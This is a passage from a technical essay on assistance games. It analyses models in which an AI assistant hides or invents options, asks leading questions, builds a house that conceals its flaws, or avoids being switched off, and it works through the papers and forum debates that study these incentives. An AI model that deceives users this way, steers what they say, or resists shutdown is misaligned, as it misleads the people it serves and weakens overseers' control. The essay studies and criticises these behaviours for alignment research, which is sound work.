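Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which the assistant does best by interfering, corresponding to the three motives in the drug example. In the first, the assistant interferes to pass on private information. A programmer asks which of ten versions of CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips, are available to install. The assistant can see which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, but the programmer can't. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove any version from the list. This gives it 1,024 possible actions, only one of which hides nothing. Its best action is to hide every incompatible version, so that any version the programmer then installs will work. Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves interference, and the programmer doesn't need to know that it is happening.

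The assistant misrepresents an option to learn about the user's preferences. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers and cares a lot about whether a machine uses graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), but only a little about the processor's brand. The assistant will later have to choose a machine for the user. Suppose also that both of the present machines use CPUs, so the user's choice would reveal only the favourite brand. The assistant therefore alters the display to show one of them as a GPU machine and sees which one the user picks. Getting the present choice right is worth 1 and getting the later one right is worth 10. If the assistant thought the user was equally likely to prefer GPUs or CPUs, guessing later would score 5 on average, so the deception would gain 5 later and lose at most 1 now.

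An assistant may simplify information to change what a person does. Suppose the person must run a command with one of two options. The better option is equally likely to be worth 7 or 1, and the worse one is worth 0. The full manual identifies the better option and gives the size of the difference. A short summary only identifies the better option, so a person who reads it expects a gain of 4. The person is noisily rational, with β = 1, and so makes more mistakes when less is at stake. With the manual, they almost always choose correctly when the difference is 7 but only 73.1% of the time when it is 1, and they get 3.86 on average. With the summary, they choose correctly 98.2% of the time and get 3.93 on average, so the assistant shows them the summary.

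This last result depends heavily on the human model. Emmons and colleagues motivate it by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation doesn't use the manual's length. The reader of either text knows which option is better, and makes mistakes only because the model links errors to the size of the gain. Interference also doesn't become more attractive as people become less rational. In this example, the assistant prefers the summary only if β is above about 0.77. Below that, the reader makes so many mistakes that telling them when the stakes are high is worthwhile.

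### When the reasons to interfere disappear

Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, and the human plays optimally, there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes with the human's observations. A human who receives the fuller observation can ignore the extra information and act exactly as they would have under interference, so the fuller observation can't lead to a worse result. A noisily rational human can't be relied on to do this, and Emmons and colleagues show that for any finite β there is some game in which the assistant should interfere even though neither player has private information.

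If the assistant does have private information, it needs a way to share it. An assistant that could tell the programmer which versions are compatible would have no reason to shorten the list. If the assistant can send the human unlimited information, at least one optimal pair of policies again involves no interference.

In the example of the invented GPU machine, the user needs to communicate with the assistant. In principle the user could reveal the preference without a channel, by following a code such as "pick the machine on the left if you like GPUs", and the assistant could then leave the display alone. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, since the user would have to ignore which of the two machines they prefer. With channels in both directions, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the user chooses in the ordinary way and the assistant hides nothing. The assistant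 could also ask, but Emmons and colleagues are interested in assistants that make many decisions for someone, and answering a question each time would burden the user.

Emmons and colleagues also judge the filtering as a whole policy, rather than one list at a time. The shortened list omits information, but a programmer who knows that the assistant always removes exactly the incompatible versions learns something from it that the full list would not have revealed. As a whole policy, then, the filtering doesn't make the programmer's observations less informative. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this broader sense. Information never hurts a single decision maker, and their result extends this rule to two cooperating players. The invented GPU machine and the short summary still count as interference when judged as whole policies.

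*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2025) studies an assistant that can either let a human switch it off or avoid the switch, when each knows things the other doesn't. Even when the human is perfectly rational, an optimal assistant sometimes avoids being switched off. Extra communication never lowers their expected reward, but a channel with limited capacity can make the assistant defer to the human less often. A designer who adds such a channel to reduce interference may therefore lose some control over the assistant.

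### How much private information is worth hiding things for

Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated shopping game. There are five products, each with two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product's worth is the sum of the two. The human sees one quality of each product. The assistant sees the other quality for some number of products and may hide any products before the human chooses. Hiding a product can stop the human from choosing one that the assistant judges to be poor, but it may also remove the one that the human could see was excellent. They ran 30,000 simulated games for each setting.

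When the assistant had no private information, every hidden product lowered the reward. The more it could see, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a limit. For a human who always picks the best of the visible products, the rules of the game give these averages:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees nothing extra | Assistant sees the second quality of two products | Assistant sees the second quality of all five |
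|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

Even an assistant that sees the second quality of every product gains less than 0.1 by hiding some of the products. Hiding four is no better than hiding none, because the choice then depends only on what the assistant knows instead of only on what the human knows.

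They also varied the human's rationality while the assistant saw two private qualities. At β = 0.01 the human chooses almost at random, and the assistant did best by hiding four products, in effect making the choice for the human. For a completely random chooser, this raises the average from 1.0 to 1.21. The assistant has to leave more options open as the human becomes more competent. The game has no human subjects, and its simulated shopper infers nothing from a missing product, so the figures are better evidence of the incentive's direction than of its likely size in practice.

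### Whether this is manipulation

Emmons and colleagues deliberately call this interference rather than deception. They show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things the person considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Interference leaves such a person less certain but not misled. The assistant also acts for the person's benefit, and people accept similar treatment from each other. For example, a pharmacist who takes recalled medicines off the shelf hasn't manipulated the customers. Carroll and colleagues treat harm as one of the signs of manipulation, and here the person is better off on average.

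But calibration depends on knowing the policy, and the filtering in the CUDA example works even if the programmer doesn't know it. A programmer who assumes the short list is complete will wrongly believe that the missing versions are unavailable. The user choosing a computer sees a machine that doesn't exist. In both cases the assistant has an incentive to influence someone, acts on it as part of a plan, and may do so without the person's knowledge, so harm is the only one of Carroll and colleagues' marks that is clearly absent.

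The appeal to a shared goal is also weaker than it looks, because a person may mind being tricked, and an assistant that truly shared their goal would take that into account. In the drug example, the trick question beats the neutral one by 0.5, so such an assistant would not ask it of anyone who would give up more than 0.5 to avoid being confused. But Emmons and colleagues' definition compares only actions with the same immediate reward, so it assumes that withholding information from a person is not bad for them in itself. Under that assumption, it is hardly surprising that a helpful assistant sometimes does it.

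Another disagreement is over whether to judge the assistant by its intentions or its behaviour. Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that a correctable system must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers, which is a condition on its intentions. Carey and Everitt start from this proposal but replace it with conditions on behaviour, because an outsider can test these without examining the system's internals or assuming that it maximises anything. They acknowledge that their conditions allow some manipulation. For example, a system could cure cancer and also manipulate someone into giving it more computing power. If the combined result was good for that person, they would have no need to switch the system off, even if they were vigilant.

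Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers tell users when an assistant is interfering and let them override it. A practical way to separate the cases is to ask whether the interference would still work if the user knew about it. If the assistant announced that it had removed the incompatible versions, the programmer would still install one of the others, and the short summary would work just as well with a note that a full manual exists. If it announced that the GPU machine was fictitious, the user would go back to choosing between processors, and the assistant would learn nothing about GPUs. The trick question about the drug would also fail if the assistant explained the trick before the person answered. The invented machine and the trick question count as manipulation, even from an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants, because they work only while the person misunderstands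 what is happening.

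## When the assistant's model of the human is wrong

The assistants in the last section knew exactly how people would respond to a trick question or a shortened list. A real assistant has to estimate this and may get it wrong. In the simplest case, it uses a single mistaken model of humans both to predict what people will say and to infer what they want. It still expects its posterior to equal its prior on average, so it has no motive to steer the learning, but the beliefs it ends up with can be far from the truth.

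### A leading question mistaken for a neutral one

Suppose the assistant believes that people answer the leading question about the drug correctly 80% of the time, just as they do the neutral one. It then expects a reward of 1.0 from either question, so it has no reason to avoid the leading one. If the leading question is a few words shorter, and the time saved is worth 0.01 to the person, the assistant will ask it. It doesn't choose that question to get a yes, because it expects a yes only 44% of the time.

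The person says yes, as everyone does. The assistant's belief that they want the drug rises from 0.4 to 0.727, so it gives them the drug. In fact only 40% of the people who say yes want it, so the true value (leaving aside the 0.01) is −1, the same as for giving the drug without asking. The neutral question would have been worth 1.0.

Asking again makes the assistant more confident without giving it new information. If it treats each answer as independent evidence, every yes multiplies the odds that the person wants the drug by 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2).

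| Number of yeses | Assistant's belief that the person wants the drug | Reward it expects from giving it | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | −1.00 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.727 | +2.27 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.914 | +4.14 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.977 | +4.77 | −1 |

This repetition seems prudent to the assistant because, under its model, deciding on three answers instead of one raises the expected reward from 1.0 to 1.48 if asking carries no penalty. The assumption that the answers are independent would be doubtful even for the neutral question, since someone who misunderstands it once will probably misunderstand it again.

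Here the fixed true reward removes the assistant's motive to steer what it learns, but the harm remains. An assistant that foresaw that the human would say yes, but still treated the answer as 80% reliable, would also have the motive. That would require two inconsistent models of the human, and this assistant has only one.

The assistant can't detect its mistake from the calculation itself. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, a wrong model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward, which may differ from the person's actual reward. In the standard game the assistant never observes the reward, so it can't learn from bad outcomes that its model is wrong. It could notice that people say yes more than 44% of the time, but only if it allows for the possibility that its model is wrong.

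*Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses agents whose available models are all wrong. The agent's policy determines which data it sees, its beliefs settle on whichever available model fits those data best, and it plans rationally with that model. For example, the drug assistant might ask one patient after another the leading question, keeping the 80% fixed and using the answers to estimate how many people want the drug. If every patient says yes, the best fit is that everybody wants the drug, because any smaller share would predict even fewer yeses.

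### Why behaviour alone can't supply the right model

The assistant could try to correct its model of the human by observing people, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a limit on what it can learn this way in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

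Even if an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation, every reward function fits that behaviour. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour regardless. An agent in this position also has no safe policy, because for any policy it follows, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

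The drug example has the same ambiguity in miniature. If 44% of people say yes to the neutral question, at least three explanations fit:

- 40% of people want the drug, and people answer correctly 80% of the time;
- 44% want it, and everybody answers correctly;
- 60% want it, and people answer correctly only 20% of the time.

Under the last explanation, the assistant should give the drug to the people who say no.

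Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward as the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. They find three absurd explanations among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing at all, and the planner just produces their behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. Each action they take earns 1, any other action earns 0, and they always choose the highest immediate reward.
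- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always chooses the lowest immediate reward.

Any correct explanation can be run to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation is that description plus a few instructions, so its length is close to the minimum.

Another rival explanation, which is harder to dismiss as a trick, reverses both the true planner and the true reward. It describes a person who wants the opposite of what the real person wants and pursues it in exactly the wrong way, so the two behave identically. This description is hardly any longer than the true one, so we can't distinguish a reward function from its negative by preferring simpler explanations.

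Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to define what counts as a mistake, although people disagree about this between cultures and sometimes with themselves. If the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation is only as simple as the absurd ones, so simplicity still doesn't select it. The choice of programming language matters too, since a contrived language could give the true explanation the shortest program.

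### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly rational. Assuming that people are right more often than wrong would exclude the explanation in which 60% want the drug and most of them deny it.

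Some assumptions concern a person's internal reasoning. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. Her cards suggest that she will win, while Bob's confidence suggests that she will lose. She wants the money if she based her decision on her cards, and wants to flatter Bob if she based it on his confidence. An observer who could read her reasoning could tell which she wants, but would first have to know what the parts of that reasoning represent.

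The designer of an assistance game makes an assumption of this kind by choosing a human model, so the theorem doesn't show that such games must fail. It does show that people's behaviour can't confirm the assumption, although it can sometimes refute it. An assistant that expects people to say yes 44% of the time and hears yes every time has evidence that something is wrong with its model. It gets no such evidence if its model predicts people's behaviour perfectly but is wrong about what they want.

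Learning people's biases and rewards from data has also been hard in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2019 study in which Shah and colleagues learned the two in separate steps and met significant difficulties. Skalse and Abate expect better psychology and more data to improve models of humans, but never to make them free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters a great deal whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the learned reward.

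### How large an error does harm

In the drug example, the harm depends on which question the assistant misjudges. Suppose it believes that whichever question it asks is the neutral one, so it gives the drug after a yes and withholds it after a no. The table gives the error in its model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over people who want the drug and people who don't. The error is 0 if the model is right.

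| Question that the assistant takes for the neutral one | Error in the human model | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 1.0 |
| Discouraging | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| Half-leading | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Leading | 1.05 | −1.0 |
| Trick | 1.15 | −2.5 |

The assistant is wrong about how people answer the discouraging and half-leading questions, but it still does the right thing after either answer. It may, however, choose a worse question than it could have. The two larger errors lead to worse results than withholding the drug, because they make the assistant give the drug when it wouldn't with a correct model.

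Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, investigate whether the effects of small errors are generally this mild. They first prove that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of observed actions, a person can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and still have their reward inferred badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. But the proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of only the exact actions that appear in the data, and real biases are unlikely to match those actions so precisely.

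Their second theorem excludes such people. It assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to reward, so that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. (The formal condition is that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in θ.) The expected squared error in θ is then at most

(2/c) × error in the human model

where c is a positive constant from the smoothness condition and the error is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person meets. Under this condition, improving the human model steadily lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

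Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards the real players, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad kept falling. This is encouraging, but they assume that a correct model would identify the reward uniquely, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They also measure error in θ, and point out that in some environments a small disagreement about reward can cause a large loss.

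The kind of error matters as well as its size. Misjudging how consistently someone chooses is among the milder errors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this error is equivalent to multiplying the reward by a constant, which leaves the order of the person's preferences unchanged, and that the resulting suboptimality grows with the square of the mismatch. In the drug example, if people answer a question correctly with probability a, acting on their answer is worth 5(a − 0.6). An assistant that expects 80% accuracy and gets 70% still earns 0.5, and it does harm only if accuracy falls below 60%.

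Mistakes about what a person could see or choose tend to be worse. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. If the assistant assumes they can see both, it infers that the distant reward isn't much better. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality impaired inference far more than the irrationality itself did. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who couldn't properly assess the cheaper of two packages. A robot that overlooks this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the worst possible feedback for the best, and its beliefs move towards the opposite of the true reward, as the drug assistant's do with the trick question.

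An assistant can also be wrong because it misses signals, as the robot does in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game. After seeing one block, the robot can raise its belief in the right shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). A belief of 0.2 can rise no higher than 1/3, however rational the robot assumes the person is.

More data reduces some of these errors and worsens others. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates an observer who is wrong about how uncertain a learner was at the start. The observer's errors are largest early on and generally shrink with more observations, because the learner's initial beliefs matter less over time. The drug assistant, however, repeats its error with every answer, so each additional yes moves it further from the truth.

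### People who are still learning what they like

The standard game assumes that the human knows θ, but people often discover what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when an assistant overlooks this. A multi-armed bandit is a set of slot machines, called arms, that pay out with different unknown probabilities. In each round the human asks for an arm, and the assistant pulls that arm or another one. Only the human sees the payout, so the assistant has to learn from the requests.

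They simulated 50 rounds with four arms and five kinds of human learner, and trained a robot to assist each kind. They also tested each robot with kinds of learner it had not trained with, and tested another robot designed for a human who already knows the best arm and occasionally slips. The table gives the change in total reward compared with leaving the human alone.

| How the simulated human learns | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes the human already knows the best arm | Robot that assumes the first kind of learner |
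|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the arm with the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Keeps an arm after a win and switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Picks arms in proportion to their chance of being best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Favours arms that might turn out to be good (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Learns almost optimally (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

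When the robot ignored the fact that the human was learning, the results were worse than with no help in every case but one. Chan and colleagues prove that the damage can be permanent. In one example, there are two arms, one of known value and one of unknown value. The human always asks for whichever arm looks better so far, and the robot pulls whichever arm the human has requested most. An unlucky start can lead the human to stop requesting the unknown arm even if it is the better one. Once both settle on the known arm, neither tries the unknown arm again, so the human never gets the evidence that would change their mind.

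The results in the last column are more encouraging. A robot that assumed one kind of learner helped all four of the imperfect learners, although it was wrong about three of them. A model can therefore be wrong in detail and still be useful if it accounts for the fact that people learn. The experiment used no real people, and the one learner that benefited despite the earlier false assumption follows a rule that researchers have used to model how people behave in such tasks. The results show that this mistake can do harm, but they are weak evidence that it usually would.

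An assistant that assumes less about how a person learns is less likely to be wrong, but it can infer less about what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) first assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by predicting that their latest choice is the best one. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rewards, so the observer may learn that someone prefers one option without learning by how much. An assistant would need to know how much to decide whether the preferred option is worth extra time or money. The paper also proves a result under a stronger assumption. If the person is noisily rational and their estimates converge on the truth, the observer can recover the rewards from how often the person chooses each option.

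### Human models built from data

The Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues is the largest test so far of an assistance game with real people. Their training method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from planning. A neural network uses the history of play to estimate which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these estimates to simulate sequences of actions and choose between them. An assistant trained by a standard trial-and-error method, which had to learn prediction and planning together, barely helped the person. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

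They compared eight human models, and the four below show the pattern. Two of the eight were trained only to build the house efficiently. The others imitated recorded players, some with added planning towards the goal.

| Human model | Error in predicting real players' actions (lower is better) | Share of the house built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder, trained by trial and error | 12.23 | 99% |
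| Efficient builder, trained with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The efficient builders predicted people's actions badly and worked much faster than people did. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated, and it built about half as much as real players in the same time. The researchers chose imitation with planning, which came close to people on both measures. A model can therefore predict single actions well and still not behave like a person over a whole task.

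In simulation, the assistant trained with this model built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. The study with real players is better evidence, because the simulated human was the one the assistant had trained with. Each player built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, once alone and once with each of three helpers. Players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness and an assistant trained to imitate a human helper 1.7. They were impressed that after someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant would remove others like them.

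The experiment avoided Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assigning people their goals. The recorded players saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so the researchers knew the goal behind every action and only had to learn how people pursue it. The spacecraft game also assigned players their goals. Researchers can't assign whether a patient wants a drug, and a human model that works for assigned goals may not work for goals people form themselves.

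Chatbot training gives some idea of how a poor model of the human affects what an assistant learns. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained language-model assistants on conversations with simulated users. As in an assistance game, the simulated user had an aim that the assistant couldn't see, though the judges scoring the conversation could see it. When the simulator was a language model told to play a user, the assistant learned to score well with it but did no better with real people. In a study with 283 participants, it won 51% of comparisons with the version that hadn't had this training. An assistant trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages won 58%. Using a larger model as the simulator helped when it was fitted to real messages, but not when it was only told to play a user.

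A simulator can be useful without being fully accurate. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that question-asking strategies carried over from imperfect simulated users to people. But people answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, an effect that the simulator's simple model of impatience was not designed to capture.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids inferring a reward, partly because acting on a slightly wrong one can be harmful. Instead, it trains an assistant to increase how much the person's actions affect what happens next. In the drug example, such an assistant might put the drug within reach and leave the decision to the person. With the error rate assumed earlier, that choice is worth 1.0 whatever the assistant believes about leading questions. The assistant can act without a model of the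 human, but the proof that this approach serves people's goals still relies on one, because it assumes that people are noisily rational and that their possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen.

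## When the assistant predicts with one model and learns with another

The drug assistant in the last section misread the answer to the leading question, but it had no motive to seek that answer, because having one would require two inconsistent models of the human. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor debated on a forum whether a value learner could develop such a motive.

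### The forum dispute

Armstrong argued that CIRL leaves its model of the human underspecified, since it requires little more than a human who knows the reward. If the AI assumes that people are perfectly rational but can also predict and manipulate what they do, it could make a person confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward is easiest to maximise. Armstrong didn't expect a richer model of human error to help, because the AI could also steer its conclusions about what counts as a bias toward that reward.

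In reply, Christiano asked whether anyone had seen an implementation that would behave like this. He considered an AI that wrongly believes people always report their preferences correctly, and that could easily make someone say they like death. If it updates on hearing this, it hasn't recognised that its own action produced the words. But an AI that doesn't recognise that its actions affect what people say has no reason to choose an action for that effect. Christiano wrote that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior," however wrong its model. He allowed two exceptions, in which designers write the updating rule by hand instead of deriving it from a model, or let the person's preferences depend on what the AI does.

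Taylor made the same point with the heroin case that supplied the running example's figures. In that case, the person speaks only after the AI has given or withheld the heroin. The AI believes that what they say is equally reliable either way. It would therefore learn nothing extra by giving heroin to someone who probably doesn't like it, so it withholds the heroin. Armstrong replied that his AI could predict how giving the heroin would affect the person's answer. Taylor then tried to write down the agent Armstrong had in mind.

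### An agent with two models

Taylor's agent has an inference model, Q, and a predictive model, P. With θ in place of her utility functions, a for the AI's action, y for the person's response and w for the resulting state of the world, the parts are:

- Q(θ), a prior over what the person may want;
- Q(y | θ, a), the assumed probability of each response from a person with that θ;
- P(y | a), the probability of each response according to the predictive model;
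- P(w | y, a), the probability of each resulting state of the world.

Once the person has responded, the agent estimates what they want from Q alone:

Q(θ | y, a) = Q(θ) Q(y | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ Q(θ′) Q(y | θ′, a)

To choose an action, it calculates how much reward it will later estimate, but it takes the probabilities of the responses from P:

score of a = Σ_y P(y | a) Σ_w P(w | y, a) Σ_θ Q(θ | y, a) R(w; θ)

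Q also makes predictions, and averaged over the prior, it gives a probability of 0.44 that someone who has received heroin will say they like it. A consistent agent that uses Q throughout therefore scores giving heroin at 0.44 × 2.27 − 0.56 × 3.57 = −1. But P correctly predicts that everyone who has received heroin will say they like it. The two-model agent therefore replaces 0.44 with 1 and 0.56 with 0, which raises the score to about +2.27. Withholding heroin still scores 0, so this agent gives it.

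Taylor called the design really weird and inconsistent with the research on CIRL, and knew of nobody who had proposed it as a good way to learn human values. Armstrong answered that he had meant a different agent. His AI, described in the follow-up post *Heroin model*, has a single model in which people are always rational. It fits their behaviour to that assumption by letting the reward depend on what has happened, so that in the model someone might want heroin only if the AI has forced it on them.

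Christiano still asked why anyone would keep two models, since Q already predicts behaviour and the AI could plan with it. If Q is bad, the AI will do badly whatever else it has. Armstrong answered that the two models serve different purposes. P describes what people will do, but that alone can't show what they value. Q supplies the interpretation, for instance that everything people do is rational.

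Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which came a year later, strengthens the answer given in the thread, because an AI's predictions can keep improving while its interpretation of behaviour stays as the designers set it. Taylor came close to this point when she asked whether bad predictions would lead the AI to replace its model over time. If the AI replaced the model everywhere, it would be consistent again. But if it replaced the model only for prediction, where the errors show up, it would become an agent that predicts with one model and learns with another, which nobody had proposed.

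In an earlier post, copied on Arbital, Christiano described what a consistent design needs. In his example, a robot has to deliver an item and thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants it at home and a 40% chance that they want it at the office. If the robot maximises the reward it currently thinks most likely, it will go out of its way to avoid the user, whose feedback might send it to the office. One solution is to give the robot a single joint distribution over everything it might observe and everything the user might want, and have it maximise expected reward given all its observations, including future ones. If a correct delivery is worth 1, meeting the user raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 1, so the robot seeks the user out. Taylor's agent also judges actions by what it will believe after future observations, but it has no joint distribution, because P and Q disagree about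 what it will observe.

### How the two-model agent ranks questions

Suppose the drug assistant now has two models. P correctly predicts how people answer each question, and Q treats every answer as 80% reliable. After a yes, the assistant gives the drug and credits itself with 2.27. After a no, it withholds the drug and gets 0. The score of a question is therefore the probability of a yes multiplied by 2.27.

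| Question | Probability of a yes | Posterior the agent expects to hold | Agent's score | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 1.00 | 0.727 | 2.27 | −1.0 |
| Half-leading | 0.70 | 0.552 | 1.59 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 0.44 | 0.400 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Discouraging | 0.32 | 0.330 | 0.73 | 1.6 |

The agent ranks the four questions in the reverse of their true order. It prefers the leading question to the neutral one, by 2.27 to 1.0, because the leading question will get a yes. The agent is therefore steering what it learns, even though θ is fixed before it acts and it treats θ as fixed.

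The agent would ask the leading question even if doing so upset the person enough to lower the reward by 1. It would still score asking at 1.27, while the true expected reward would fall to −2. The agent also won't give the drug without asking, which it scores at −1, even though it is certain what the answer will be. Similarly, the child in the gridworld made an unnecessary trip to its mother. If the agent can ask the leading question three times, it expects three yeses and a reward of 4.77.

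A one-model assistant doesn't behave like this, whether it understands the leading question or mistakes it for the neutral one. An assistant has the motive only if it correctly predicts what people will say but misinterprets what their words mean. Better prediction can therefore make the problem worse. Armstrong also concludes this about his own version in *Heroin model*.

### The step of the proof that fails

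The proof that the expected posterior equals the prior needs the probability of each history and the probability of θ given that history to come from the same distribution. For the two-model agent they don't, and the expected posterior is

Σ_y P(y | a) Q(θ | y, a) = Σ_y [P(y | a) / Q(y | a)] Q(θ, y | a)

If P and Q predict the same responses, every ratio in square brackets is 1 and the sum is the prior, Q(θ). For the leading question, the ratio is 1 / 0.44 = 2.27 for a yes and 0 for a no. Under Q, the joint probability that someone wants the drug and says yes is 0.32, and multiplying this by the ratio for a yes gives the expected posterior of 0.727. The agent gains whenever it can make a favourable response more common than Q predicts.

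Christiano's dilemma has the same limit as the proof. It relies on the assumption that an AI which updates on someone's words can't also know that it caused them, which is true if the AI predicts and learns with the same distribution. Taylor's agent applies Bayes' rule correctly within Q, but as a whole it expects its beliefs to move in a known direction, so it isn't a Bayesian agent in Christiano's sense. Christiano and Taylor were right about the standard game, and the exception they found lies outside it because the agent uses more than one model, even though θ is still fixed.

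### Circular preferences and a house with hidden flaws

The forum author orthonormal traced several failures of CIRL to a similar split. The assistant keeps updating as though the human were playing the game optimally, even if its model of the world shows that they aren't. The examples came from discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and readers can check the payoffs in two of them against Taylor's formula.

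In the first, a person's preferences run in a circle. They choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, they choose A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The assistant can show any two options, or all three at a penalty of 1. It considers two rewards equally likely:

- under θ₀, A is worth 0, B is worth 10 and C is worth 5;
- under θ₁, A is worth 0, B is worth 5 and C is worth 10.

Orthonormal concludes that the assistant will show only B and C, see the person choose B, and become confident of θ₀. Taylor's formula leads to the same conclusion. The expected score is 10 for showing only B and C, and 7.33 for showing all three, because the person then chooses B or C five times in six (scoring 9 after the penalty) and otherwise chooses A (scoring −1).

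But a one-model assistant that expects optimal play would make the same choice, because it expects 10 from the pair and 9 from all three. It would reach the same false conclusion afterwards. The two rewards are equally easy to satisfy, so neither assistant gains by believing θ₀. The example therefore shows harm from a wrong model of the human, as in the last section, but not yet steering.

Changing the payoffs can give the two-model agent a motive to steer what it learns. Suppose B is worth 20 under θ₀, and the penalty applies to showing two options instead of three. The one-model assistant now shows all three, because it expects 15 from doing so and 14 from showing two. The two-model agent scores showing all three at 11.67 and showing only B and the other remaining option at 19. It accepts the penalty and hides A because the person will then choose B, which makes them appear to have the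 more valuable reward.

In the original example, a person with circular preferences has no true reward among the hypotheses, so there is no standard for measuring the harm. Orthonormal doesn't specify any later decision in which the assistant would use its mistaken belief. If the person chooses A, which neither hypothesis allows, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero.

In the second example, the assistant builds a house, and the person then either approves it or has it torn down. The assistant builds a flawless house 80% of the time, and it can always hide any flaws. A rejected house is worth 0, and an approved house built normally is worth 10. If the assistant built it manipulatively, hiding any flaws, an approved house is worth −100 to someone who objects to manipulation (θ₀) and +11 to someone who thinks manipulation is wonderful (θ₁).

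Orthonormal gives no prior. If θ₀ and θ₁ are equally likely, the three kinds of assistant score the manipulative house as follows:

| Assistant | What it expects after building manipulatively | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One correct model | The person approves, whatever they want | −44.5 |
| One model that assumes optimal play | The person approves only under θ₁ | 5.5 |
| Two models | The person approves, which proves θ₁ | 11 |

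The normal house is worth 8 if the person tears down the flawed ones and 10 if they approve everything. (The payoffs leave unclear whether a flaw makes an approved normal house worth less.) Only the two-model agent builds manipulatively, and it would do so at any nonzero prior probability of θ₁. Orthonormal writes that the cooperative solution is also to build manipulatively and let the person reject a flawed house. With the stated payoffs, that is true only if the prior probability of θ₁ is above about 73%, or 91% if the normal house is worth 10.

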